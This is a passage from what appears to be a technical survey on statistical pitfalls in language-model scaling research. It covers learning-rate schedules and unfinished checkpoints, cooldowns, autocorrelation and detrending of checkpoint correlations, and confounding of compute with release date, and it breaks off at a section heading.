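Unfinished models may be good enough for choosing between model sizes, even though they give the wrong level of performance. Kaplan and colleagues had concluded that a developer with more compute should increase model size faster than data, with ten times the parameters calling for only about 5.5 times the tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the two should grow about equally, and suspected that the treatment of learning-rate decay explained the disagreement. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving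 Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, showed that it did not. They traced the difference to other causes, including last-layer compute that Kaplan and colleagues had left out and a warmup that was too long for small models. They could find the best balance of size and data with a constant learning rate, but Hägele and colleagues note that models left unfinished in this way perform worse than they could.

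In some settings, the learning-rate schedule also changes how fast performance improves with scale. *Optimal Learning Rate Schedules under Functional Scaling Laws* (2026) shows mathematically that the shape of the final decay can change the exponent of the scaling law in a simplified model of training. *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates* (2026) reports that neural networks approximating particle physics calculations scale significantly worse with a constant learning rate than with a cosine schedule. Results from language models may therefore not carry over to other kinds of network.

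### Fitting scaling laws to every checkpoint

The one-point rule is expensive, and Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, tested whether researchers need it. They collected training losses for 485 models from more than 40 families and fitted over 1,000 scaling laws of the form

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where L is the loss, N and D are parameters and training tokens as before, and the other five symbols are constants to estimate. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. In each family, the researchers fitted the law to the smaller models and used it to predict the losses of the largest.

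Including checkpoints from throughout the runs made the predictions substantially more accurate than using only the end of each run. The best scaling laws typically had an average error of about 4%, compared with 18% when assuming that the largest model would do no better than the best smaller one.

The exception was the start of training. Choshen and colleagues recommend discarding roughly the first 10% of checkpoints, because the loss often spikes or rises then. They tested this by removing all checkpoints from the first 10 billion tokens. For some families, including Pythia and Meta's OPT, this cut the error from above 15% to between 4% and 10%. Ten billion tokens is only about 3% of Pythia's run, so a few early points had caused much of the error. Removing fewer tokens gave noisier results, and removing more made little difference.

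The test probably favoured laws fitted to checkpoints somewhat. The laws had to predict the largest model's loss at checkpoints from 30% of the way through its run onward, as well as its final loss. A law fitted to unfinished small models already includes some of the effect of an unfinished schedule, which helps it predict the loss of an unfinished large model. Choshen and colleagues assumed that the schedule's effect was negligible and suggested that future laws include it. Scoring the same laws only on final losses would show how much of the improvement remains.

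Li and colleagues were more doubtful about using checkpoints. They refitted scaling laws to two sets of models with up to about a billion parameters, their own and those of Porian and colleagues. For each set, they compared fits using only final checkpoints, all checkpoints, and all checkpoints after the first 10%, 20% or 50% of training. Adding checkpoints sometimes made the fit more stable and brought it closer to the Chinchilla law, but they judged the effect "unreliable" because it depended on other decisions in the fitting. However, fits with checkpoints often changed less when they varied those other decisions.

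Choshen and colleagues measured how well a law predicts the loss of a larger model, while Li and colleagues tested whether the fitted law stays the same, especially the balance of parameters and data it implies for budgets far beyond those of the models they trained. Several sets of constants can give similar losses within the range of the data but imply very different balances outside it. Checkpoints may well help predict a larger model's loss yet be unreliable for estimating that balance. A fitted law's closeness to the Chinchilla law is also weak evidence of accuracy, since the Chinchilla law is itself an estimate.

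### Cooling down a copy of the model

A better-controlled approach is to finish each checkpoint before measuring it. The developer keeps the learning rate constant for most of the run and lowers it only in a short final phase, the cooldown. Because the schedule before the cooldown doesn't depend on when the run will end, researchers can copy any saved checkpoint and train the copy a little longer while its learning rate falls to zero. The main run continues at the constant rate.

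Hägele and colleagues found that ending training with a cooldown works about as well as a cosine schedule. For a model with 210 million parameters, a cooldown over the last 20% of steps gave almost exactly the same loss as the best cosine run of the same length. A model with a billion parameters averaged 46.2% on a set of benchmarks after a cooldown and 46.3% with the cosine schedule. The loss improved noticeably once the cooldown began, as did scores on some benchmarks but not others. A chart of checkpoints without a cooldown would therefore understate some abilities for most of the run.

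The method saves a lot of compute. Measuring a model at 10, 15, 20 and 25 tokens per parameter with four separate runs takes a total of 70 tokens per parameter. With cooldowns over the last 10% of each run, the main run needs to reach only 22.5, and the four cooldowns add 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5, for a total of 29.5, or 42% as much. Hägele and colleagues estimated in the same way that compute for the full set of Chinchilla models would have fallen from 5.59 × 10^23 to 2.36 × 10^23 FLOP.

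*LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes using the method to train a series of Japanese language models. The developers chose it partly because they might change the total number of tokens later and wanted comparable checkpoints at several scales. In a 500,000-step test on a small model, long cooldowns gave a lower loss than a cosine schedule and better average scores in both Japanese and English.

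A cooled-down checkpoint still differs from a model trained from scratch for that length. According to *Survey of Optimizers*, the best peak learning rate may depend on how many tokens the developer plans to train on, so a rate chosen for a long run may be wrong for a short one. Developers often switch to better data during the final decay, as with the two OLMo models. If researchers do this in each cooldown, they measure the combined effect of the new data and the lower learning rate.

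Averaging the parameters of recent checkpoints takes even less compute, because it needs no extra training. It cancels some of the noise that a high learning rate causes. In the experiments by Hägele and colleagues, it clearly lowered the loss, but not by as much as a proper cooldown did.

### Laws that include the schedule

Researchers can also leave the checkpoints as they are and put the learning rate into the formula. Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*, model the loss at step t as

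L(t) = L₀ + A × S(t)^(−α) − R(t).

Here S(t) is the sum of the learning rates at all steps so far, a rough measure of how far training has moved the model. R(t) is the further reduction in loss that comes from lowering the rate. As a first approximation, R(t) is proportional to how far the rate has dropped from its peak. The full version adds up the effect of each small cut:

R(t) = B × Σ (η_(k−1) − η_k) × [1 − (1 + C × η_k^(−γ) × S_k(t))^(−β)],

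where η_k is the rate at step k and S_k(t) is the sum of the rates from step k to step t. The expression in square brackets is close to zero just after a cut and then climbs towards one, so each cut takes effect gradually. L₀, A, B, C, α, β and γ are constants to estimate.

The formula separates the two ways a halfway checkpoint differs from a finished model. With the cosine schedules above, and measured in units of the peak rate, the learning rates of the 100,000-step run add up to about 41,800 by step 50,000, compared with 27,500 for the completed 50,000-step run. The checkpoint has moved about 50% further. But its rate has dropped by only 45% of the peak, compared with 90% for the finished model, so on the first approximation it has had only half the reduction in loss that comes from lowering the rate. The comparison by Hägele and colleagues suggests that this missing reduction matters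 more than the extra movement.

Luo and colleagues fitted the law to three training runs at a time, none longer than 24,000 steps, then used it to predict the loss throughout runs that had other schedules or were three times as long. For models of 25 to 400 million parameters, the average error in predicted loss was about 0.004 to 0.005. They also compared the law with the older one-point-per-run method at predicting the final loss of a 128,000-step run. The law, fitted to the full loss curves of two short runs, used about a fifth of the compute and had less than a third of the error of the older method, which was fitted to the final losses of six completed runs.

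Once fitted, such a law can estimate the loss a run would have reached if its schedule had ended at a given checkpoint. But its constants have to be estimated separately for each model size, so it can't by itself predict the effect of adding parameters. It was also somewhat less accurate at higher peak learning rates. Finally, it predicts loss, and estimating benchmark scores from that loss adds the errors that Lourie and colleagues documented.

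### A fit through 17 checkpoints of one run

A recent paper from Ant Group and Shanghai Jiao Tong University shows how a curve through raw checkpoints can mislead. Huang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Soup*, continued the training of Ling-3.0-Tiny, a language model that had already processed 30 trillion tokens. They kept the learning rate constant after a short warmup, saved a checkpoint every 25 billion tokens, and averaged accuracy over 41 benchmark tests. To the first 17 checkpoints, up to 425 billion tokens, they fitted

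accuracy (%) = 67.2 − 1.34 × (C/C₀)^(−0.455),

where C is the compute used since this stage of training began and C₀ is its value at the first checkpoint. R² was 0.594.

Training went on to 600 billion tokens, and the later checkpoints got worse. Huang and colleagues left them out of the fit and extended the curve past them as a dashed line, which reaches 66.9% at 600 billion tokens. Including them would not have made the curve turn down, because this kind of formula can only rise towards a ceiling. The decline motivated their paper. They suggest that a model of fixed size gains less and less from a limited body of text, and that random fluctuations can make individual checkpoints worse than their neighbours.

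The fitted gain in accuracy is also small, from 65.9% to 66.9% as compute grows 17-fold. The 17-fold figure depends on where the count starts. Counted from the beginning of the model's training, tokens grow by 1.3%, from 30.025 to 30.425 trillion. Plotted against total training compute, the same 17 points would have a very different slope.

These checkpoints were also unfinished, since their learning rate had never been lowered. When Huang and colleagues averaged the parameters of 12 good checkpoints from the same run, the merged model scored between 68.3% and 68.6%, depending on the run, or about 1.5 points above the extended curve. Part of this gain may come from choosing the checkpoints by validation accuracy, which was not fully independent of the reported score. Even so, leaving the checkpoints unfinished probably lowered accuracy by more than the 17-fold increase in compute raised it.

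### More checkpoints or more runs

Cooldowns and schedule-aware laws make checkpoints more comparable with finished models, but checkpoints from the same run still aren't independent of one another, because they share a random seed, the number that determines the starting parameters and often the order of the data. According to Choshen and colleagues, the seed alone can change the loss by up to 4%. On the curve Kaplan and colleagues fitted, lowering the loss by 4% takes about 2.3 times the compute.

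Most runs probably agree much better than that. Luo and colleagues trained a model with 25 million parameters three times with different seeds, and the losses had a standard deviation of only about 0.001. But three runs of one small model aren't enough to tell how often a run goes unusually well or badly. Choshen and colleagues found that adding a single atypical model, such as the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, could make a scaling law's predictions worse, and that such a model was hard to spot from the other data. An atypical model's checkpoints don't help identify it, since they tend to be off in the same direction.

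Suppose the loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.03, and each checkpoint adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. Averaging 100 checkpoints from one run removes nearly all the checkpoint noise, but the estimate still has an error of about 0.03 because every checkpoint shares that run's deviation. Averaging one checkpoint from each of four runs gives an error of about 0.016, roughly half as large.

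Huang and colleagues found the same limit when merging models. They compared merging 12 closely spaced checkpoints from one run with merging six from each of two runs. The merged model from two runs scored higher at every token budget they tested. According to their mathematical analysis, this is because averaging within a run can't remove an error that all its checkpoints share.

Extra checkpoints can still improve a prediction of loss, as Choshen and colleagues found, because they show the shape of each run's curve in more detail. But they give almost no evidence of whether another run would have followed the same curve. A law fitted to 500 checkpoints from five runs may predict a sixth run well. For estimating how compute affects models in general, though, the effective sample size, or the number of independent observations the checkpoints are equivalent to, may be closer to five than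 to 500.

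## Why quantities that drift during training correlate

Within a single training run, a high correlation between compute and score is almost guaranteed. Compute grows in proportion to the step number if the batch size is fixed. If the score rises from each checkpoint to the next, its Spearman correlation with compute is exactly 1, whether it rises from 25% to 90% or from 25.0% to 25.1%, so the coefficient shows that the score rose but not by how much. If the score never falls but sometimes stays level, the ties make the coefficient slightly lower.

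The Pearson correlation also depends on how large the rise is compared with the noise. If a score climbs steadily by 10 points and has independent measurement errors with an SD of 1 point, its correlation with compute is about 0.94. If the SD is 3 points, the correlation is about 0.69. The p-value adds little, because nobody expects a learning model's scores to be unrelated to how far training has progressed.

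Researchers also correlate two metrics measured at the same checkpoints, such as benchmark accuracy and some property of the model's internals, to see whether one could explain or predict the other. These correlations tend to be high too, because most measurable properties of a network drift as it trains.

### Shared trends and random wandering

The statistician George Udny Yule gave the classic example in *Why Do We Sometimes Get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?* (1926). Between 1866 and 1911, the share of marriages in England and Wales that took place in the Church of England and the death rate both fell, with a correlation of about 0.95. Nobody would expect a fall in the share of Church of England marriages to make people live longer, though Yule imagined an enthusiast attributing both declines to the progress of science.

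The size of such a correlation is easy to predict. If two quantities x and y each follow a straight line over time t, plus noise that is unrelated between them, then

r_xy ≈ r_xt × r_yt.

Two metrics that each correlate at 0.9 with the training step will therefore correlate at about 0.81 with each other. Yule's correlation of 0.95 requires only that each series correlate at about 0.975 with the calendar year.

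Quantities can also correlate without any trend. In a random walk, each value equals the previous one plus a random step, so the series has no preferred direction but can still wander far from where it started. In *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics* (1974), Clive Granger and Paul Newbold generated 100 pairs of independent random walks with 50 values each and regressed one member of each pair on the other. By the usual test, the relationship was significant at the 5% level in about three-quarters of the pairs. Peter Phillips proved in 1986 that the t statistic in such a regression tends to grow with the square root of the number of observations, so with enough data the relationship almost always appears significant.

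The correlation in Yule's example comes from a shared trend, and the one in Granger and Newbold's comes from autocorrelation, the tendency of neighbouring values to resemble each other. Training runs usually have both. Accuracy trends upward in any successful run. Each checkpoint also starts from the previous one's parameters, so a run that is slightly ahead of its usual curve at step 80,000 is probably still ahead at step 81,000.

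Repeating the training run helps to distinguish a correlation due to a shared trend from one due to wandering. A shared trend gives the correlation the same sign in each run, because accuracy rises and the other metric drifts the same way every time. With wandering, the sign varies between runs and the correlation averages out near zero. More runs therefore work well against autocorrelation but not against a shared trend, which researchers have to remove within each run.

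### How many observations a run contains

Autocorrelation matters because it makes correlations vary more by chance. For two unrelated series of n checkpoints, the variance of r is about

(1/n) × [1 + 2 Σ ρ₁(k) ρ₂(k)],

where ρ₁(k) is the correlation between the first series and the same series k checkpoints later, ρ₂(k) is the same for the second series, and the sum runs over k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. (These are autocorrelations, not Spearman correlations.) With independent observations the sum is zero and the variance is 1/n. In the simplest model of autocorrelation, each value keeps a fixed fraction of the previous value's deviation from the average and adds fresh noise, so ρ(k) = ρ^k. The sum is then a geometric series, and the effective sample size is

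n_eff ≈ n × (1 − ρ₁ρ₂) / (1 + ρ₁ρ₂),

where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the autocorrelations between neighbouring checkpoints.

Pythia is a convenient case. Each model's 154 checkpoints consist of one from before training, ten from steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and 143 from every thousandth step between 1,000 and 143,000. If both metrics have an autocorrelation of 0.95 across those last 143, ρ₁ρ₂ is 0.9025 and

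n_eff ≈ 143 × 0.0975 / 1.9025 ≈ 7.

The table gives the result for other values, along with the smallest correlation that would reach p < 0.05.

| Autocorrelation of both metrics | Effective sample size | Smallest significant correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 143 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 86 | 0.21 |
| 0.8 | 31 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 15 | 0.51 |
| 0.95 | 7 | 0.75 |

The two autocorrelations enter this formula only as a product. If one metric is pure noise from one checkpoint to the next, that product is zero and n_eff equals n, however smooth the other metric is.

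The formula assumes that both series are stationary, meaning that they vary around a constant average by a constant amount, and a score that rises throughout training violates this assumption. The trends have to be removed before the sample size is corrected. Otherwise, by the product rule above, two unrelated metrics with strong trends still have an expected correlation of 0.81, and the correction only widens the interval around it.

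Autocorrelation is harder to estimate in short runs. Removing a straight line from a short series also removes some of its slow fluctuations, so the estimated autocorrelation is too low. With 20 checkpoints and a true autocorrelation of 0.9, the estimate will average only about 0.6. The formula would then give an effective sample size of about 9 instead of 2.

### Controlling for the training step

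The most common way to remove a trend is to fit each metric against the step and correlate the residuals, which are the parts that the fit leaves unexplained. With straight-line fits, this gives the partial correlation:

r_xy·t = (r_xy − r_xt r_yt) / √[(1 − r_xt²)(1 − r_yt²)].

When both metrics correlate at 0.9 with the training step, their partial correlation controlling for the step is zero if they correlate at 0.81 with each other, and about 0.47 (0.09/0.19) if they correlate at 0.90.

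The result depends on fitting a trend of the right shape. Most scores rise quickly at first and then level off, so subtracting a straight line leaves a curved residual. Two metrics that both followed the logarithm of the training step exactly would still have a correlation of 1 even after a straight line is subtracted from each. A more flexible curve solves this, but if something changing inside the model drives accuracy, and both change gradually over the whole run, subtracting the curve will also remove most of the evidence for that effect.

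The method can't be used for compute itself. Within a run, compute is proportional to the step, so it has no residual to correlate with anything, and the formula gives zero divided by zero. Separating compute from steps requires several runs that use different amounts of compute per step, for instance because their batches or models differ in size.

Detrending can also create patterns that weren't in the data. Shoeb, Tanvin and colleagues (2026) encountered this in *Theory-Guided Instance-Dependent Early Stopping via Second-Order Loss Dynamics*, which studies when an image classifier can stop training on individual examples. Their theory assumed that the noise in each example's loss was independent from one epoch (one pass through the training data) to the next. To check this, they first subtracted a five-epoch moving average to remove the trend. The residuals had an autocorrelation of −0.298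 one epoch apart and −0.348 two epochs apart, which looked like strong evidence against the assumption.

The filter had produced both numbers. Subtracting a five-point average makes each residual equal to 0.8 times its original value minus 0.2 times each of its four neighbours. Neighbouring residuals are therefore correlated even if the original values are independent, because they are computed from some of the same values. Their covariance is 2 × (0.2 × 0.2) − 2 × (0.8 × 0.2) = −0.24 times the original variance, and each residual's variance is 0.8 times the original, so the autocorrelation is −0.30. The same calculation for a distance of two gives −0.35. When Shoeb and colleagues removed a straight line instead, the data had an autocorrelation of −0.025, close to the −0.021 that removing a line produces from pure noise.

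Running the same procedure on simulated noise, as they did, is an easy way to check any detrending method. The distortion also affects correlations between metrics. For two unrelated noise series of 143 checkpoints each, both passed through the five-point filter, the variance formula above gives an effective sample size of only about 99.

### Correlating changes

Another remedy is to correlate the changes from one checkpoint to the next instead of the values. A straight-line trend becomes a constant and drops out, and a random walk turns back into the independent steps it was built from. This would remove the spurious correlations between Granger and Newbold's pairs.

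However, taking differences amplifies noise. If the noise is independent across measurements, differencing once doubles its variance. Shoeb and colleagues show that the variance is 6 times the original after a second differencing and 20 times after a third.

Measurement error can hide most of the correlation between changes in benchmark scores, because a model changes little between neighbouring checkpoints late in training. Suppose the real changes have an SD of 0.2 points and each score has a measurement error of 1 point. The error in a change is then about 1.4 points, and real changes make up only 2% of the variance in measured changes. A metric that predicted the real changes perfectly would correlate with the measured ones at only about 0.14. A low correlation between changes is therefore weak evidence that two metrics are unrelated.

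Changes over longer intervals contain more signal, but the intervals overlap if a new one starts at every checkpoint. Two intervals of ten checkpoints that start one checkpoint apart share nine-tenths of their length, which brings the autocorrelation back.

### Treating runs as the replicates

The safest approach is to calculate one detrended correlation for each run and then check how consistent the correlations are across runs. Autocorrelation within a run still makes each estimate noisy, but it no longer inflates the number of observations, because each run counts as one.

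In *Why Does Train–Validation Separation Emerge?*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) combined this with several of the other remedies. They studied fine-tuning, in which an already trained model learns a specific task. Accuracy on the training examples often keeps rising after accuracy on new examples has levelled off, and they wanted to know what changes inside the model as this gap grows. They measured how strongly each training example pulled on each of a set of parameters, then calculated how much this pattern differed between examples, which they called dispersion.

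They fine-tuned three language models on six tasks, with five runs for each combination, or 90 runs in all. The table gives the average within-run correlation between dispersion and the accuracy gap.

| Comparison | Average correlation | Runs with a positive correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Raw values | 0.84 | 90 |
| After removing a linear trend | 0.77 | 89 |
| After removing a quadratic trend | 0.47 | 82 |
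| After removing a logarithmic trend | 0.44 | 79 |
| Changes over one epoch | 0.59 | 85 |

The first row has the highest numbers but is the weakest evidence. If both quantities rise in every run, their raw correlation will always be positive, whether or not they are related. The lower rows are more convincing because the correlation is still positive in most runs after the trend is removed. The fall from 0.77 to 0.47 also suggests that the two quantities shared a curved trend that the straight-line fit missed.

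The accuracy gap had an average correlation of 0.69 with the epoch. By the product rule, a shared straight-line trend could hardly have produced a correlation above about 0.69 between the gap and dispersion, even if dispersion had followed the epoch perfectly. The raw correlation between the two was higher, averaging 0.84.

Smoothing both series first raised the raw average to 0.90 and the average for changes from 0.59 to 0.77. These increases are less impressive than they look, because smoothing removes noise but also makes neighbouring values more alike, which increases chance correlations as well as real ones.

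The 90 runs are not fully independent either, because they started from only three pretrained models. It is more cautious to group them into the 18 combinations of model and task. With a linear trend removed, the average correlation was positive in all 18, ranging from 0.30 to 0.92.

A second experiment by the same team shows that raw correlations can be misleading. It used artificial data in which the researchers controlled how much of the information in each example was unique to that example. Across 15 runs, dispersion had an average correlation of 0.89 with the gap in accuracy and 0.83 with the gap in loss, and every run was positive for both. These raw correlations didn't show which association would remain after the researchers removed a linear trend. The correlation with the accuracy gap was then still 0.55, but the correlation with the loss gap was −0.145, with only six runs positive.

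In the artificial task, Li, Fan and colleagues also copied a partly trained model and, in one copy, made the examples in each batch pull on the parameters more equally. Both copies then trained on the same data. At full strength, the intervention reduced the accuracy gap by a median of 0.5 points when it began at the start of training, but by 4.9 to 11.8 points when it began at one of the three latest stages. In five runs where it began at the same stage, the gap shrank every time. It shrank because accuracy fell more on the training examples (5.4 points) than on new examples (1.0 points). This is better evidence of a causal role than any of the correlations, though it comes from artificial data.

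### Swapping metrics between runs

When several runs follow the same schedule, a researcher can test for a shared trend without assuming its shape by pairing one run's accuracy with another run's internal metric, step by step. Any correlation between the mismatched series must come from the trend the runs share, since nothing particular to one run could link them. Kenneth Harris recommended this kind of permutation for recordings of brain activity in *Nonsense Correlations in Neuroscience* (2020).

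Suppose two metrics have an average correlation of 0.84 when both come from the same training run and 0.80 when they come from different runs. Nearly all of the 0.84 then reflects how the metrics usually change during training. If the average for different runs were 0.30 instead, most of the 0.84 would be specific to the individual run.

The p-value is the share of all possible pairings that give an average correlation at least as high as the true pairing does. Three runs allow only six pairings, so the p-value can't be lower than 1/6. Four runs allow 24 pairings and five allow 120, so a useful test needs at least about five runs with the same settings, which is how many Li, Fan and colleagues had for each model and task. Shuffling the checkpoints within one run would give many more permutations, but it destroys the autocorrelation and so makes almost any two drifting metrics look significantly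 related.

The test becomes too strict if the runs share more than a schedule. For example, the Pythia models were trained on data in the same order, so an unusual stretch of text could shift measurements for several of them at the same step. Mismatched pairs would then share some real fluctuations, which the test would count as part of the trend.

### A score that competes with the learning rate

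A metric can correlate fairly well with an outcome and still predict it less well than a much simpler metric. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for moments in training when a tiny disturbance leads to a noticeably different model. They trained a small language model for 5,000 steps and copied it at ten checkpoints. In each copy, they slightly altered either the weights or the optimizer's running record of past gradients. They then trained the altered and unaltered versions for another 200 steps on the same data.

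At step 2,000, changing the weights by one part in 100,000 led to updates that differed by 96% of their own size after 200 steps. At step 4,000, the difference was only 4%. The loss barely changed in either case. Each comparison is an experiment and doesn't depend on any correlation across checkpoints, because the two versions differed only in the initial change to the weights.

The researchers also proposed a sensitivity score that they could calculate from a checkpoint without continuing the run. Across the ten checkpoints, the score had a correlation of 0.640 with the final difference in updates. The correlation was 0.984 for the learning rate, which the developer sets in advance, and 0.979 for the size of the model's updates. Liu and colleagues accept that the size of the training step explains much of the outcome.

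The score did better at predicting how fast the difference grew, with a correlation of 0.731, though the learning rate's correlation was higher, at 0.872. When the researchers controlled for the learning rate and the update size, the partial correlation between score and growth was 0.692 (p = 0.057). The test behind that p-value has six degrees of freedom (ten checkpoints, minus two for the controls and two for the correlation itself), so it treats ten checkpoints from one run as independent. Any autocorrelation left in the residuals would make the real uncertainty larger.

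The learning rate's correlation of 0.984 needs the same caution, because the learning rate falls for most of the run and anything else that falls along the same curve would correlate with the outcome equally well. Retraining with a 20% lower learning rate tests its role better. In that run, the more sensitive checkpoint still had a difference of 0.78, compared with 0.16 for the less sensitive one.

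Liu and colleagues repeated the main comparison in three runs with different random seeds. The high-scoring checkpoint led to larger differences in all three, but it also came earlier in training than the other checkpoint each time (step 2,000 versus 4,000, 1,500 versus 5,000, and 3,500 versus 5,000). These comparisons therefore can't separate the effect of the score from the effect of the training stage.

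A further analysis compared checkpoints from different seeds at the same training step, with nearly equal learning rates and losses. Across ten pairs, the updates differed by a median of only 0.003 more for the higher-scoring checkpoint, and disagreement over individual tokens was slightly lower. In the first run, the checkpoints at steps 2,000 and 4,000 had differed by 0.92. Scores from the same step may be too similar for a fair test, but the stage of training probably explains most of the large contrast in the original comparison.

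The researchers also checked whether the score could improve predictions for a run not used to fit them. Adding it to simple measures such as the learning rate and current loss reduced the error for two outcomes, by 4% and 6%, and increased it for two others, by 3% and 4%. Their test randomly flips the sign of each run's result. Three runs allow only eight combinations of signs, and the two most extreme make up a quarter of these, so the test couldn't have given a p-value below 0.25.

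The best evidence that the score contains new information comes from an intervention. Liu and colleagues used the score to decide when to stabilize training and compared this with an equally strong schedule based on gradient size. The score-based schedule reduced the average difference in updates to 0.227, compared with 0.244 for the gradient-based schedule, at almost the same loss. This 7% advantage is much smaller than the correlations might suggest.

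### P-values for correlations with internal geometry

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, studied how models arrange information internally as they train. A model represents each text as a long list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. One of the paper's metrics, RankMe, estimates how many of these dimensions the points really use:

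RankMe = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i),

where p_i is the share of the variance along direction i. If the variance is spread equally over k directions, RankMe is k.

The researchers correlated RankMe with accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, across the checkpoints of six models. For five Pythia models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, the correlations ranged from −0.64 to −0.89, with p-values from 0.003 to 2 × 10^−7. For an OLMo-2 model with 1 billion parameters, the correlation was −0.62, with a p-value of 3 × 10^−9. The paper calls all six correlations highly significant.

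The Pythia p-values match the ordinary formula for 20 independent observations, and the OLMo-2 p-value matches it for about 77. OLMo-2 has the weakest of the six correlations but the smallest p-value, only because it has more checkpoints in the analysis.

Allowing for autocorrelation greatly changes these numbers. The smallest Pythia model in the comparison has a correlation of −0.76 and a published p-value of 0.0001. If both metrics had an autocorrelation of 0.5 between neighbouring checkpoints, the effective sample size would be 12 and the p-value about 0.004. With an autocorrelation of 0.8, the effective sample size would be between 4 and 5 and the p-value about 0.2. For OLMo-2, an autocorrelation of 0.9 would raise the p-value from 3 × 10^−9 to about 0.1. The true autocorrelations may be higher or lower, and because both metrics also have trends, even the corrected p-values are probably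 too small.

The agreement between the six models is more persuasive than any one p-value, because random wandering would have produced a mixture of signs. But a shared trend could also explain that agreement. Accuracy rises in every run, so if RankMe falls over most of every run for some unrelated reason, all six correlations will be negative. Correlating detrended values or changes, as Li, Fan and colleagues did, would be a much better test.

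Li, Agrawal and colleagues tested the finished models directly by deleting parts of their representations. When they kept only the ten directions with the most variance, accuracy for the smallest of the five Pythia models fell from 84% to 23%, about the level of guessing. Removing those ten and keeping the rest left accuracy at 85%. The model relies on many directions at once, but this doesn't establish that a falling RankMe makes it more accurate. The researchers call their findings mainly correlational.

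### One coefficient for a rise and a fall

The negative correlations with RankMe also hide a change of direction. According to the same paper, RankMe falls briefly at the start of training, rises as the model learns common short phrases, and then falls again. SciQ accuracy improves during both the rise and the second fall, so the two metrics first move together and then in opposite directions. The coefficient for the whole run mostly reflects the second fall, which lasts longer.

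People take longer to read words that are unexpected in context, and language models can estimate how unexpected each word is. Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best with About Two Billion Training Tokens*, tested how well such estimates from Pythia checkpoints predicted reading times. For most of the models, the fit improved until about training step 1,000 and then got worse, while the models kept improving at predicting text.

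The peak at step 1,000 comes less than 1% of the way through Pythia's training. Of the 143 checkpoints at every thousandth step, 142 come after it, so a correlation across them would be strongly negative and would not show that the fit had improved earlier. A study of only the checkpoints up to step 1,000 would find the opposite, and each result would be correct for the part of training it covered.

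### How checkpoint spacing changes the result

The choice of checkpoints can change the sign of a correlation. Suppose a metric rises by one point with each doubling of the step count until about step 1,000, then falls by one point with each further doubling. Across 18 Pythia checkpoints at roughly successive doublings, from step 1 to step 128,000, its Spearman correlation with compute is about 0.42. Across the 143 evenly spaced checkpoints, it is −1. Across every checkpoint after step 0, it is about −0.84, because the evenly spaced checkpoints greatly outnumber the early ones.

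Each of these correlations weights the stages of training differently, so none is the true correlation for the run. Even spacing gives most of the weight to late training, when the model has already learned most of what it will learn. Spacing by doublings gives as much weight to the first 256 steps as to everything after step 512.

Checkpoint spacing also determines whether a researcher sees an early change. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) followed Pythia-1.4B through 19 checkpoints spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. It described each document's internal representation by how distinguishable the document was from others and how many dimensions the variation within the representation used. In the deeper layers of eight fully trained models, these two numbers fell in one small region. In Pythia-1.4B, the share of documents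 and layers in that region jumped from almost zero to the vast majority between steps 256 and 512.

The first two checkpoints in an evenly spaced series would be steps 0 and 1,000, on either side of the jump. Such a series would have shown hardly any change, because the untrained model also happened to fall in the region. Song and colleagues could tell that this starting position was a coincidence from a second metric, which measured how far each layer's effect carried over into the next. At step 0 this metric was still at the level typical of untrained models, and it fell to nearly zero in the same interval as the jump.

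Two metrics that change together like this will correlate highly across the 19 checkpoints, but nearly all of the correlation comes from one event. Adding checkpoints before and after the jump would make the correlation look more reliable without providing a second event. More checkpoints between steps 256 and 512 would at least show which metric moved first, and retraining the model with another seed would show whether the two still move together.

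## Separating the effect of compute from that of release date

Newer models are usually trained with more compute than older ones, and with better methods. Compute for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year between 2010 and May 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*. Over the same years, researchers improved model designs, training data and the tuning that follows pretraining. Fitting a line to score and compute alone counts all the gains from these improvements as an effect of compute.

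Researchers call improvements in method algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes it as a shift in the curve of capability against training compute. A better method moves the curve to the left, so a developer needs less compute to reach the same capability. Researchers therefore usually measure algorithmic progress as a gain in efficiency. A threefold gain means that a developer can match an older model with a third of its training compute.

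### The bias from leaving out the date

Suppose a model's score depends on both compute and date:

score = a + β log C + γt + error,

where log C is the base-10 logarithm of training compute and t is the release date in years. β is the gain from ten times the compute at a fixed date, and γ is the yearly gain at fixed compute. If the error is unrelated to either variable, someone who fits a line to score and log C alone will get a slope of

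cov(log C, score) / var(log C) = β + γ × cov(log C, t) / var(log C) = β + γδ.

Here δ is the slope from regressing release date on log compute, or how much later, on average, a model with ten times the compute came out. The extra term, γδ, is omitted-variable bias. It is zero only if release date has no effect of its own or is uncorrelated with compute.

If compute grows 4.1-fold a year and every model lies exactly on that trend, log C rises by 0.61 a year, so a tenfold increase takes δ = 1/0.61, or about 1.63 years. If β is 5 points per tenfold increase in compute and γ is 6 points per year, a regression on compute alone gives a slope of 5 + 6 × 1.63, or about 15 points, of which only a third is the effect of compute.

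The bias is smaller when compute grows faster, because each tenfold increase then takes less time. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, which would lower the slope to 13.6. Scatter around the trend reduces the bias more. If release dates have an SD of one year and compute varies around its trend with an SD of 0.6 orders of magnitude, δ drops to 0.83 and the slope to about 10. A chart that includes small recent models is therefore less biased than one limited to the largest model of each year.

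The slope of 15 still correctly predicts the score of a model that has ten times the compute and comes out 1.6 years later, as long as both trends continue. But a developer who used ten times as much compute on a run this year would gain only 5 points. The same bias affects charts of score against date. In this example, scores rise by 6 + 5 × 0.61, or about 9 points a year, but they would rise by only 6 if compute stopped growing.

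### What happens when the date is added

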